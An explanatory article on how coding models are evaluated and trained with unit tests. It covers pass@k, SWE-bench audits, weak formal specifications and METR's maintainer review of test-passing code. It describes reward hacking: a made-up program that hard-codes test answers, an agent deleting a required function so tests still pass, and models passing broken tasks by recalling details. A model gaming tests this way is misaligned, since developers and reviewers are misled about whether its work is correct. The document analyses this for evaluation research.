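# Code generation and what developers want: the limits of tests, and preference as a measure

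## What a test checks and what a developer asks for

Code generation means producing a computer program from a description of what it should do, usually written in ordinary language. Large language models now do much of this work inside products such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, where a developer types a request and gets back anything from half a line to a change spread over many files. The companies that build these models need to tell good code from bad, both to compare models and to train new ones, and they mostly do this by running the code against tests. Code that passes does what the tests check, which may not be what the developer wanted. Researchers now study how large this difference is and how to measure it.

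### From a request to a program

A language model writes code as it writes any other text, one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model takes the problem description as input and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draw is partly random, the same request can produce a different program on every run.

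In the basic form of training, a model learns to assign high probability to code that people have already written. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early GitHub Copilot, this way on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub projects. They found that Codex also imitated poor code. When the text before the cursor contained subtle bugs, it tended to write worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt told it to write correct code, and the effect grew with model size. Similarity to existing code is a poor guide to whether a program works, so someone has to run the program to find out.

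### Unit tests and pass@k

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls another piece of code with a known input and compares the result with the expected answer. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a model to add a function that returns a customer's most recent orders. The project might hold these two tests for it:

```
def test_newest_first():
    add_order(customer=17, number=101, date="2026-01-05")
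    add_order(customer=17, number=102, date="2026-02-11")
    add_order(customer=17, number=103, date="2026-03-02")
    assert recent_orders(17) == [103, 102, 101]

def test_no_orders():
    assert recent_orders(18) == []
```

The upper test gives customer 17 three orders and checks that the function returns them with the newest first. The lower one checks that it returns an empty list for a customer who has never bought anything. Either test fails if the function returns anything else. Researchers call code functionally correct when it produces the required behaviour, which in practice means the behaviour somebody thought to test.

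Since a model's output varies from run to run, one pass or one failure says little about the model. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs for the same problem passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n programs per problem (n at least as large as k), count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. They then average over all problems. Take five programs of which two pass, and let k be 2. Five programs form ten possible pairs, and three of those pairs consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1 the formula gives 0.4, simply the share that passed. It is tempting to put that 0.4 into 1 − (1 − 0.4)² and get 0.64, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

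The pass rate depends heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Reaching the higher rate in practice requires running the tests on all hundred programs and keeping one that passes. But a developer waiting for a suggestion in an editor typically has no tests yet and wants to read only one program.

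### From grading models to training them

Before 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by how much its text overlapped with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that a problem has a huge number of correct solutions that look nothing like the reference. They published HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and defended the use of tests by arguing that developers also judge code this way. The best models now score above 95% on HumanEval, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

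*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to real projects. Each of its 2,294 tasks pairs a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request (a proposed change submitted for review) that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the codebase. The grader then runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, plus a median of 51 others that check older behaviour. Claude 2, the best performer at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

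Unit tests can be used to train a model as well as to grade its programs. In *CodeRL*, Le and colleagues used a test-based reward that gave a program +1.0 if it passed all its unit tests, −0.3 if it failed any, −0.6 if it crashed while running and −1.0 if it did not compile. They adjusted the model to favour programs with higher rewards. The simplest test-based reward, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints as a few lines of Python, returns 1.0 when every test passes and 0.0 otherwise.

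The practice has since grown much larger in scale. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the model of that name, describes more than 10,000 testable environments in nine programming languages, which the model's developers built from real issues and pull requests. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes applying the same kind of pass/fail signal to Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

So a developer's wish reaches the model through several steps:

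intent → written request → verifier → score → training

Intent here means what the person wants from the code, including what they did not write down. For example, the request for recent orders does not specify how many orders count as recent or whether to include cancelled ones. A verifier is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores code, in this case the two tests. Training moves the model towards whatever the verifier scores well, so it cannot recover parts of the intent that the request or the tests left out. In SWE-bench, the tests come from the people who wrote the original fix rather than from the request, and some require details that are not in the issue.

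### One request, three programs

Suppose the model writes three programs for the shop.

Program A calls the project's existing helper functions to fetch a customer's orders and sort them by date. It is a few lines long, and a newcomer could follow it.

Program B returns the same orders as A for every customer, but it repeats the sorting code instead of calling the sorting helper, so the project now contains two copies of the same logic.

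Program C reads, in effect: if the customer is number 17, return 103, 102, 101; otherwise return an empty list.

All three pass both tests, so a test-based reward gives them the same score. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the coding agents in *CodeMidas* (2026), samples a group of outputs for each request. It gives each output an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely, and outputs with a negative one less likely. If the group also includes a program D that crashes, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. D then gets an advantage of roughly −1.73, while the readable program, the duplicating one and the fake (A, B and C) get +0.58 each.

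(Had all four passed, every difference from the average would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. That is probably why the *SWE-Universe* team removes tasks that are too easy or too hard before training starts.)

The finer scale in *CodeRL* would not help here, since it distinguishes kinds of failure but gives every complete pass the same +1.0. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, calls the pass/fail reward "reliable but coarse" for a related reason, because it cannot credit good steps along the way, such as recovering from an error.

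Program C is wrong but passes the tests. This is a false pass, meaning the verifier accepts code that does not meet the intent. One more test with a different customer would expose it. Subtler mistakes can pass too. A function that ignores dates and reverses the stored orders would pass because the test adds orders oldest first, but it would fail for any customer whose orders were not added in date order.

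To measure how often incorrect programs pass HumanEval's tests, Liu and colleagues gave the benchmark 80 times as many tests and repaired some faulty reference solutions in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). Nearly every model's score fell, by up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. The problem is older than language models. Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 finding about programs that repaired bugs by random variation and selection. Most of the proposed repairs passed weak tests by deleting the functionality that failed. People write a few tests for the mistakes a human colleague would be likely to make, but an automatic search can produce other mistakes that those tests miss. Training a model is also a search of this kind, and when the model earns the reward without doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking.

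Program B behaves correctly, so it would pass any further test of its behaviour. A developer may still send it back, because whoever later corrects one copy of the sorting code is likely to forget the other. B lacks a non-functional property, which is a quality of code other than its required behaviour. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists several that test-based scores leave out, including security weaknesses, maintainability, readability, efficiency and consistency of style. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, do reject working code for such reasons.

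Machines can check some non-functional qualities of code. A time limit checks speed, and tools called linters flag style problems without running the code. The 2025 survey of code models describes rewards based on such checks, including rewards for secure and modular code, but turns to human judgement for readability and idiomatic style. Most of what developers mean by "clean" also needs human judgement.

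Two experienced developers may also disagree about whether program A or B is better without either being wrong. Many would choose A because it keeps the sorting logic in one place. A developer whose team wants to make sure that changes to a shared helper cannot break the orders code might accept a little duplication and prefer B. Requests for a certain style can lead to similar disagreements. Bamil (2025), in *Vibe Coding*, observes that developers and models can interpret a word like "approachable" differently, although his paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

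Tests can fall short of what developers want in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. If the tests miss some behaviour, better tests can catch it. If developers care about a property that tests don't examine, a linter, a human reader or a model standing in for one has to check it. If developers disagree about what they want, neither remedy is enough, because someone has to decide whose preference to follow before anyone adds, for example, a check against duplicated code.

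Benchmarks tend to understate how vague real requests are, because their makers favor clearly described tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that human annotators had screened for clear issue descriptions and sound tests. The screening makes grading fairer but leaves a "somewhat biased subset of real-world coding", with clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions. Engineers at work often get vaguer requests and must fill in the rest from experience.

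### Why tests remain in use

Tests cost so little to run that they can score more answers than any company could pay developers to read. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind *DeepSeek-R1*, trained the first version of that model for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or more than five million answers in mathematics, coding and logic. Fixed rules scored all of them, using test cases for the competition programming problems.

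Tests are also repeatable. The same program gets the same result every time, unless the test depends on something like the clock or a network connection, and two laboratories that run the same tests on the same code can compare their numbers. A person who compares programs A and B twice may give a different answer the second time.

A tidy layout or a confident comment doesn't affect a test's result, which depends on whether `recent_orders(17)` returns the expected list. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this as a reason to use fixed rules wherever possible, calling them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For reasoning tasks, including coding, the DeepSeek-R1 team went further and used no learned reward models (models trained to give a score), because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large training runs. The team did use a learned model of human preferences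 for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking too. Chen and colleagues had similarly warned in 2021 that a capable model trained on users' approval might produce code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful.

Program C shows, though, that "resistant" is too generous when the set of tests is thin. DeepSeek's own earlier paper, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), is more cautious, noting that some training problems come with few tests, which makes the raw pass/fail signal noisy. Its developers trained a reward model on the test results and used its score instead, which clearly beat the raw signal on their in-house sets of programming-contest problems. Because the reward model still learned only from test outcomes, it could help compensate for missing tests but could not learn that a developer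 might prefer A to B.

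## How intent is lost between a request and its tests

Training a coding agent takes thousands of tasks with tests, more than most teams could write by hand, so many collections, such as SWE-bench, reuse issues, fixes and tests from public software projects. Developers wrote those tests to keep one particular change from breaking later, not to grade other people's solutions to the same problem. When used for grading, the tests reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones.

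### From a merged change to a graded task

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model developers build such a task. Their software starts with a pull request that a project has merged (accepted into its code) and that links to the issue it resolves. It splits the merged change into the fix and the tests. Then it restores the project to its state before the fix and packs it into a container, a self-contained copy of everything needed to run it. Finally, it runs the tests, which must fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in place. If they don't, an AI agent reworks the test script. A model that later attempts the task never sees the tests.

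Information is lost from the start because an issue is a message between people who know the project. The Qwen team found one that sent readers to a private Slack channel for the details, which a model can't access. Another consisted of the words "do-while loop", but its tests also checked an operator unrelated to loops. An issue may also leave out project conventions and maintainers' expectations, though a model can recover some of these by reading the surrounding code.

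A pull request can do more than one issue asks for, so its tests can check behavior that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from the mathematics library SymPy. The merged change resolved three separate issues, and the tests check all three, but the task description contains only one.

The tests also depend on details of the solution they came with, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. In one of the Qwen team's examples, a program passes only if its output repeats the original author's typo.

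Running the tests before and after the reference fix catches none of these problems, because the fix was part of the same change as the tests. It has the same names and typing errors as the tests, and it reflects whatever the developers agreed on Slack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, note that the check only shows that some solution can earn the reward. The tests may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

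### Correct code that fails and wrong code that passes

A false fail occurs when the verifier rejects code that meets the intent. OpenAI describes one from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue asks for diagrams that show the type hints in a program. The developer who resolved it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the test file imports that function by name. A model can write code that draws good diagrams without that function, but the test run then stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

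A false pass is the opposite error, like program C in the shop example. Zhang and colleagues found a less blatant one in a task from the data library pandas. A model's patch ignored `into`, an option that had worked before the patch and still worked after the human fix, but the patch passed every test because none of them used that option.

An audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, measured how many tasks have tests that reject correct fixes. Two AI models read every check that the reference fix was supposed to turn from failing to passing, and flagged those that might reject a correct solution. For each flagged check, an AI agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the suspect detail. The check counted as faulty only if the tests rejected the alternative and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading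 of the issue. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour not requested in the issue.

False passes were common too. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, 26.1% broke behavior that worked in both the old code and the human fix. Another 37.3% did not get a "correct" rating from both models.

These figures depend on AI judgments of which readings of an issue are reasonable. Two of the paper's authors checked 45 flagged details without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases they agreed that the issue and the code left the matter open. The 55% may therefore be somewhat high, though hardly by enough to make the problem rare.

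### Two audits by OpenAI

OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified, the screened 500-task subset of SWE-bench, to avoid such faults. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that in 2024, three professional developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks. It picked tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out, as in the SymPy case. Another 5.1% had other problems.

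The engineers found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks they audited, which is 59.4% of those tasks and 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. They did not audit the other 362. The audit included only tasks that a strong model kept failing. A test that rejects correct code can cause such failures, so faulty tasks are probably more common in this sample than in the benchmark as a whole. The selection also makes false passes harder to find, because a model will tend to solve a task with weak tests every time, which keeps the task out of the sample.

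Passing a faulty task can be a bad sign. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned from the project's published history.

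OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. After AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

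This percentage covers the whole public set, unlike the one from February. It leaves out any faults the filter missed, since nobody reviewed the tasks it didn't flag. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by an individual who says he audited the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%, a narrower category that excludes tasks whose tests are too lenient. Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task whose description calls for one space where the hidden test requires two.

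Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models solved 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so these models must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those have weak tests. On others, the models may have guessed the missing detail or remembered it.

### Judging tasks automatically

OpenAI could pay engineers to review a few hundred tasks, but training collections are much larger. The Qwen team therefore tried to automate the review, and split it into two questions: whether the instruction contains enough information for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt, and whether the tests check what the instruction requires.

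A task can be flawed in its instruction alone or in its tests alone. The issue that pointed to Slack came with a sensible test for a real bug, but nobody could have learned about the bug from the issue's text. A task from the physics package PlasmaPy has the opposite fault. Its instruction clearly describes an import that fails when an optional package is missing, but its tests check plasma calculations, so fixing the import doesn't affect whether they pass.

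The team's judge is an AI agent that opens the project in its container, reads the code and the tests, runs commands and gives a verdict on each question. The team compared its verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which combines how often the judge is right when it assigns a label with how many of the tasks deserving that label it finds. The judge scored between 91% and 95% on clarity, depending on the set-up, but only 75% to 81% on whether the instruction and tests match. To judge the match, it has to work out from the source code which behaviour the tests exercise, and it did this best when it could also see the human fix.

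The judge can throw out many bad tasks with little effort, but it is less reliable on mismatched tests, the fault in most of the bad tasks in OpenAI's February audit.

When the Qwen team had a model attempt the same tasks many times, bad tasks were much more common among those it never solved than among those it solved often. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a small model that made eight attempts per task. Among the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it solved sometimes. The AI reviewers judged the tasks without seeing the success rates. A task with a success rate of zero may be difficult, but it will often have a bad test.

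Dropping every task that a model never solves is a crude remedy. In this sample, it would have removed only 40% of the tasks with false fails, along with the tasks that really were hard.

### Proofs and what they leave out

Replacing tests with mathematical proof might avoid these problems. In formal verification, someone writes a specification in a precise logical language. It states what the program may assume about its input (the precondition) and what must be true of its output (the postcondition). A tool called a program verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the specification. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that tests cover a finite number of inputs, while a proof covers all of them. A verifier could not prove Program C correct for every customer, because of its canned answer for customer 17.

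But the proof is only about the specification. Here is a sorting function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
    ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
    r := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the postcondition. It requires that no number in the result `r` be larger than a number after it. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list, which meets this requirement because it contains no numbers. The proof therefore succeeds for every input, although the function sorts nothing. The specification doesn't relate `r` to the input `a`. Adding `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)` would rule this program out by requiring the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

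That omission is easy to spot in a textbook problem, but experts have missed similar ones. Lahiri discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", even though an empty list always satisfies it. An automatic check caught the problem by changing the expected outputs and testing whether the specification still accepted them.

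Language models often write weak specifications too. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) tested the conditions that models insert into programs. Those from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 for holding on correct programs but only 0.26 for rejecting faulty ones. A typical weak condition is that a list has a length of at least zero, which is true of every list. A verifier doesn't reject such trivial conditions. According to *Spec-Harness* (2026), it accepts even `ensures true`. Showing the model the code as well as the request doesn't reliably help. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that faulty code can lead a model to write a specification that misses the fault.

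A specification can also cover too few inputs. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna to write and prove claims about small programs. For a simple adding loop, two of the model's three attempts proved a claim only about inputs of zero or less. A separate check of the inputs caught both.

In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, Agrawal (2026) removed one postcondition from the specification of each of 16 small programming tasks and had Claude Sonnet 5 write three programs for each task. Of the 48 programs, 42 passed verification, but only 14 passed when he put the missing conditions back. Because he made these gaps in the specifications on purpose, the experiment shows how much damage a gap can do but not how often gaps occur.

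The best evidence from real projects is in *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which provides formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Without a formal specification, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the tasks, as judged by the usual tests. When it first wrote its own specification and verified its code against that, it solved about the same share, between 83.8% and 85.6% depending on the verification tool. When it was given the ready-made specification, it solved about 95%. Only 56% of its own specifications passed an audit by AI reviewers. Most of the rejected ones were accurate about the functions they covered but left out others that the issue required.

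This result is partly encouraging for formal verification, because it shows that a capable model can use a correct specification. But the ready-made specifications contained more information than the issues did. The software that built them had access to the human fix and the hidden tests, and it tightened each specification by checking whether a program could satisfy it and still fail those tests. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, and that information alone raised the success rate to about 88%. A developer with a new request has no finished fix to draw on, and Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intent expressed in ordinary language.

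### Getting the specification from the user

Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Few users can read formal logic, so he favours asking them about concrete cases. A system called TiCoder uses a model to write several candidate programs for a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user a possible test, and the user says whether the test is correct.

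Suppose a developer requests a function that finds the shared elements of two lists, without saying whether to keep repeats. TiCoder might ask whether the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, where a few questions can settle much of what is unclear. A change that touches many files may raise far more questions than anyone would want to answer.

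Concrete cases can also help repair formal specifications. Agrawal searched for programs that satisfied his weakened specifications but gave wrong results, and used them to work out what the specifications were missing. With the repaired specifications, 39 of 48 new programs met the full requirements, compared with 14 before the repair and 44 with the original specifications. He could tell that the programs were wrong because the tasks came with known answers. For a new request, somebody would have to recognise the result as unwanted.

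Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, try to avoid asking the user questions by using what the user has already said. Their system, built at Meta, reads a developer's conversation with a coding agent and the finished code, and writes a specification in ordinary language. A second agent, given only the specification, then rebuilds the program. If the rebuilt program behaves differently from the original, the specification has left something out.

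Across 72 projects, the rebuilt programs averaged 5.06 out of 6 for agreement with the originals, and 5.74 after the system revised the specifications. In one example, the developer's own summary of the change led to a score of only 0.5. The summary described the purpose well but omitted exact rules that nobody could have worked out from the rest of the project, such as which code to return when a record can't be read and which when it can't be deleted.

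Still, the comparison is with the developer's final program, so a faithful specification will preserve any mistake the developer accepted without noticing. The method recovers what the conversation and the code reveal, but it cannot recover a wish the developer never expressed.

### What better tests can repair

If a test suite misses a case, somebody can add it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that generates extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the extra tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (about a fifth) that had passed the original tests. Earlier estimates of false passes were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

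However, harder tests can produce new false fails. The SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests by hand and had to revise or remove those for 53 of the 500 tasks because they required behaviour specific to the human fix. The highest estimate, that almost a third of passing patches are wrong, may be too high for a similar reason. Ma and colleagues had AI reviewers look for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the human fix, and the success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. But where the issue leaves a choice open, a patch can differ from the human fix and still be a good answer.

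When the tests require something that the issue doesn't mention, the remedy may be to add it to the issue. Zhang and colleagues did this and left the tests unchanged. In one task, a single extra sentence raised a model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit, and the researchers discarded the other tasks. Removing bad tasks still helped, since models trained on the audited collection scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on an unaudited set of the same size and difficulty.

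Testing cannot settle what a program should do if nobody has decided. If the online shop has never considered whether cancelled orders belong in the list of recent orders, a test can enforce either answer and a verifier can prove that the code follows it, but somebody at the shop still has to choose between them.

Tests and proofs of behaviour also miss whatever doesn't change behaviour. Ma and colleagues tried to build formal specifications for 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and failed completely on 22, because the human change had no effect that a precondition or postcondition could express. Most of those changes only renamed or moved code, though the developers evidently thought the work worth doing. A proof would miss Program B's duplicated sorting code for the same reason.

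## What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. In a study published in March 2026, it concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of this code.

### METR's blinded review

METR recruited four active maintainers. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the tests. The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from September 2025.

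The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, in private copies of their projects. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted it or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to something they would merge. METR made two decisions that favoured the models. It asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because it hadn't properly prompted the models to write any, and it deleted stray debugging files before the review.

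METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them.

### What the human baseline does to the numbers

The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Most of the rejected changes were close to mergeable. On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes 90% of the way to mergeable, which METR takes as a sign that the final decision is partly subjective.

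To allow for this, METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's code on 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, meaning the same reviewers accepted its code half as often as human code. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

Before the adjustment, the average merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the average test score. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted their code on about 23%. The adjustment divides that 23% by 0.68, which gives about 34%, or 24 points below the test score.

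The raw gap is better for predicting how often these maintainers would accept a model's first attempt, but the adjusted gap is fairer for judging the code because it accounts for the strictness that human authors face too. The adjusted gap is less certain than METR's error margins suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could easily be 13 points higher or lower than the observed 68%. A baseline of 55% would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. For the gap to disappear, the true rate would have to be only 39%, which is hard to reconcile with the observed rate.

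METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard. The models' raw scores were still 23.8 points below their test scores, so close calls can't explain most of the difference.

### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, which in METR's scheme includes wordy code and code that ignores the project's conventions. Other rejected changes were false passes, meaning they passed the tests but broke other parts of the project, had bugs, or did not fix the reported problem at all.

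*SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of longer development work, includes a case that falls between a bug and a matter of quality. An agent working on nushell, a command-line shell, deleted a function that checks whether code is inside a loop and suppressed the related error across all blocks. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere in the program happened to catch the mistake. But the written requirements included the deleted function, and future work on the compiler would need it.

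Maintainers can also object to the quality of code that works today. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program must send all warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file and the rest to the screen. The task's criteria treat this as grounds for rejecting the change. Program B has much the same problem because it contains a second copy of the sorting code.

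The mix of reasons for rejection in METR's study varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing changes. Maintainers accepted hardly more code from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes failed only on quality, where the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker there than the Anthropic models.

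### How far the result reaches

The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor whose code gets sent back can read the comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting would remove many of the quality problems, and says of the result, "we do not claim that this represents a fundamental capability limitation".

The review also lacked continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on every pull request. Maintainers knew the changes had passed a set of tests but couldn't run any themselves. The blinding was imperfect too, since a maintainer might recognise an old human change from the project's history or guess from the style that a model had written a change.

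The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. There were only four reviewers, and only one of them reviewed the pytest changes, so we can't tell whether pytest is harder for models or its reviewer is harder to please.

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. It checked this assumption on 31 failing changes covering 27 issues, and for one issue the tests had rejected a valid fix. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But METR did not choose the 31 changes at random, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that more than one in 27 issues have tests that reject correct code, so the true merge rates may be somewhat higher than METR's.

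The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. Across all five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The gap narrowed in scikit-learn. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* asked whether the merge rates in METR's data had improved at all, but five models are too few to tell.

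METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes when tests judged the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

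### Larger changes and newer models

A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had already found similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool hypothesis, and passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, however. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The human solutions in this study averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later one. The reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and they counted missing tests as a fault, which METR told the later reviewers to ignore. "None out of 15" therefore applies to long changes to projects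 with strict standards, and plenty of software has looser ones.

Code that a maintainer would send back can still be useful. METR estimated that the four passing changes needed 26 minutes of repair on average, while the original developers had spent about 1.3 hours per task. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models seem to speed up experienced developers, whom early-2025 models had slowed down. METR no longer trusts its estimate of the size of the speedup, because some developers declined to take part or kept some work out of the trial.

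Nobody seems to have repeated the blinded review with models released in 2026. The closest is FrontierCode, the benchmark with the warnings task, made by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and the others get a weighted score for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

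By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1 of the same set, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, which cites Cognition's own data. Part of the change may come from the new version, which gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. The scores also can't be compared with METR's merge rates, because Cognition chose difficult tasks, an AI model grades some of the criteria, and Lu and colleagues give no human baseline. Newer models probably write more acceptable code than those METR studied, but how much more is unknown.

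### Merge rates in real projects

Agents also open pull requests in public projects, where anyone can see what happens to them. The largest collection is AIDev, which holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Many researchers use a subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared this subset with 4,027 human pull requests from projects that had also received agents' work. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025.

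| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
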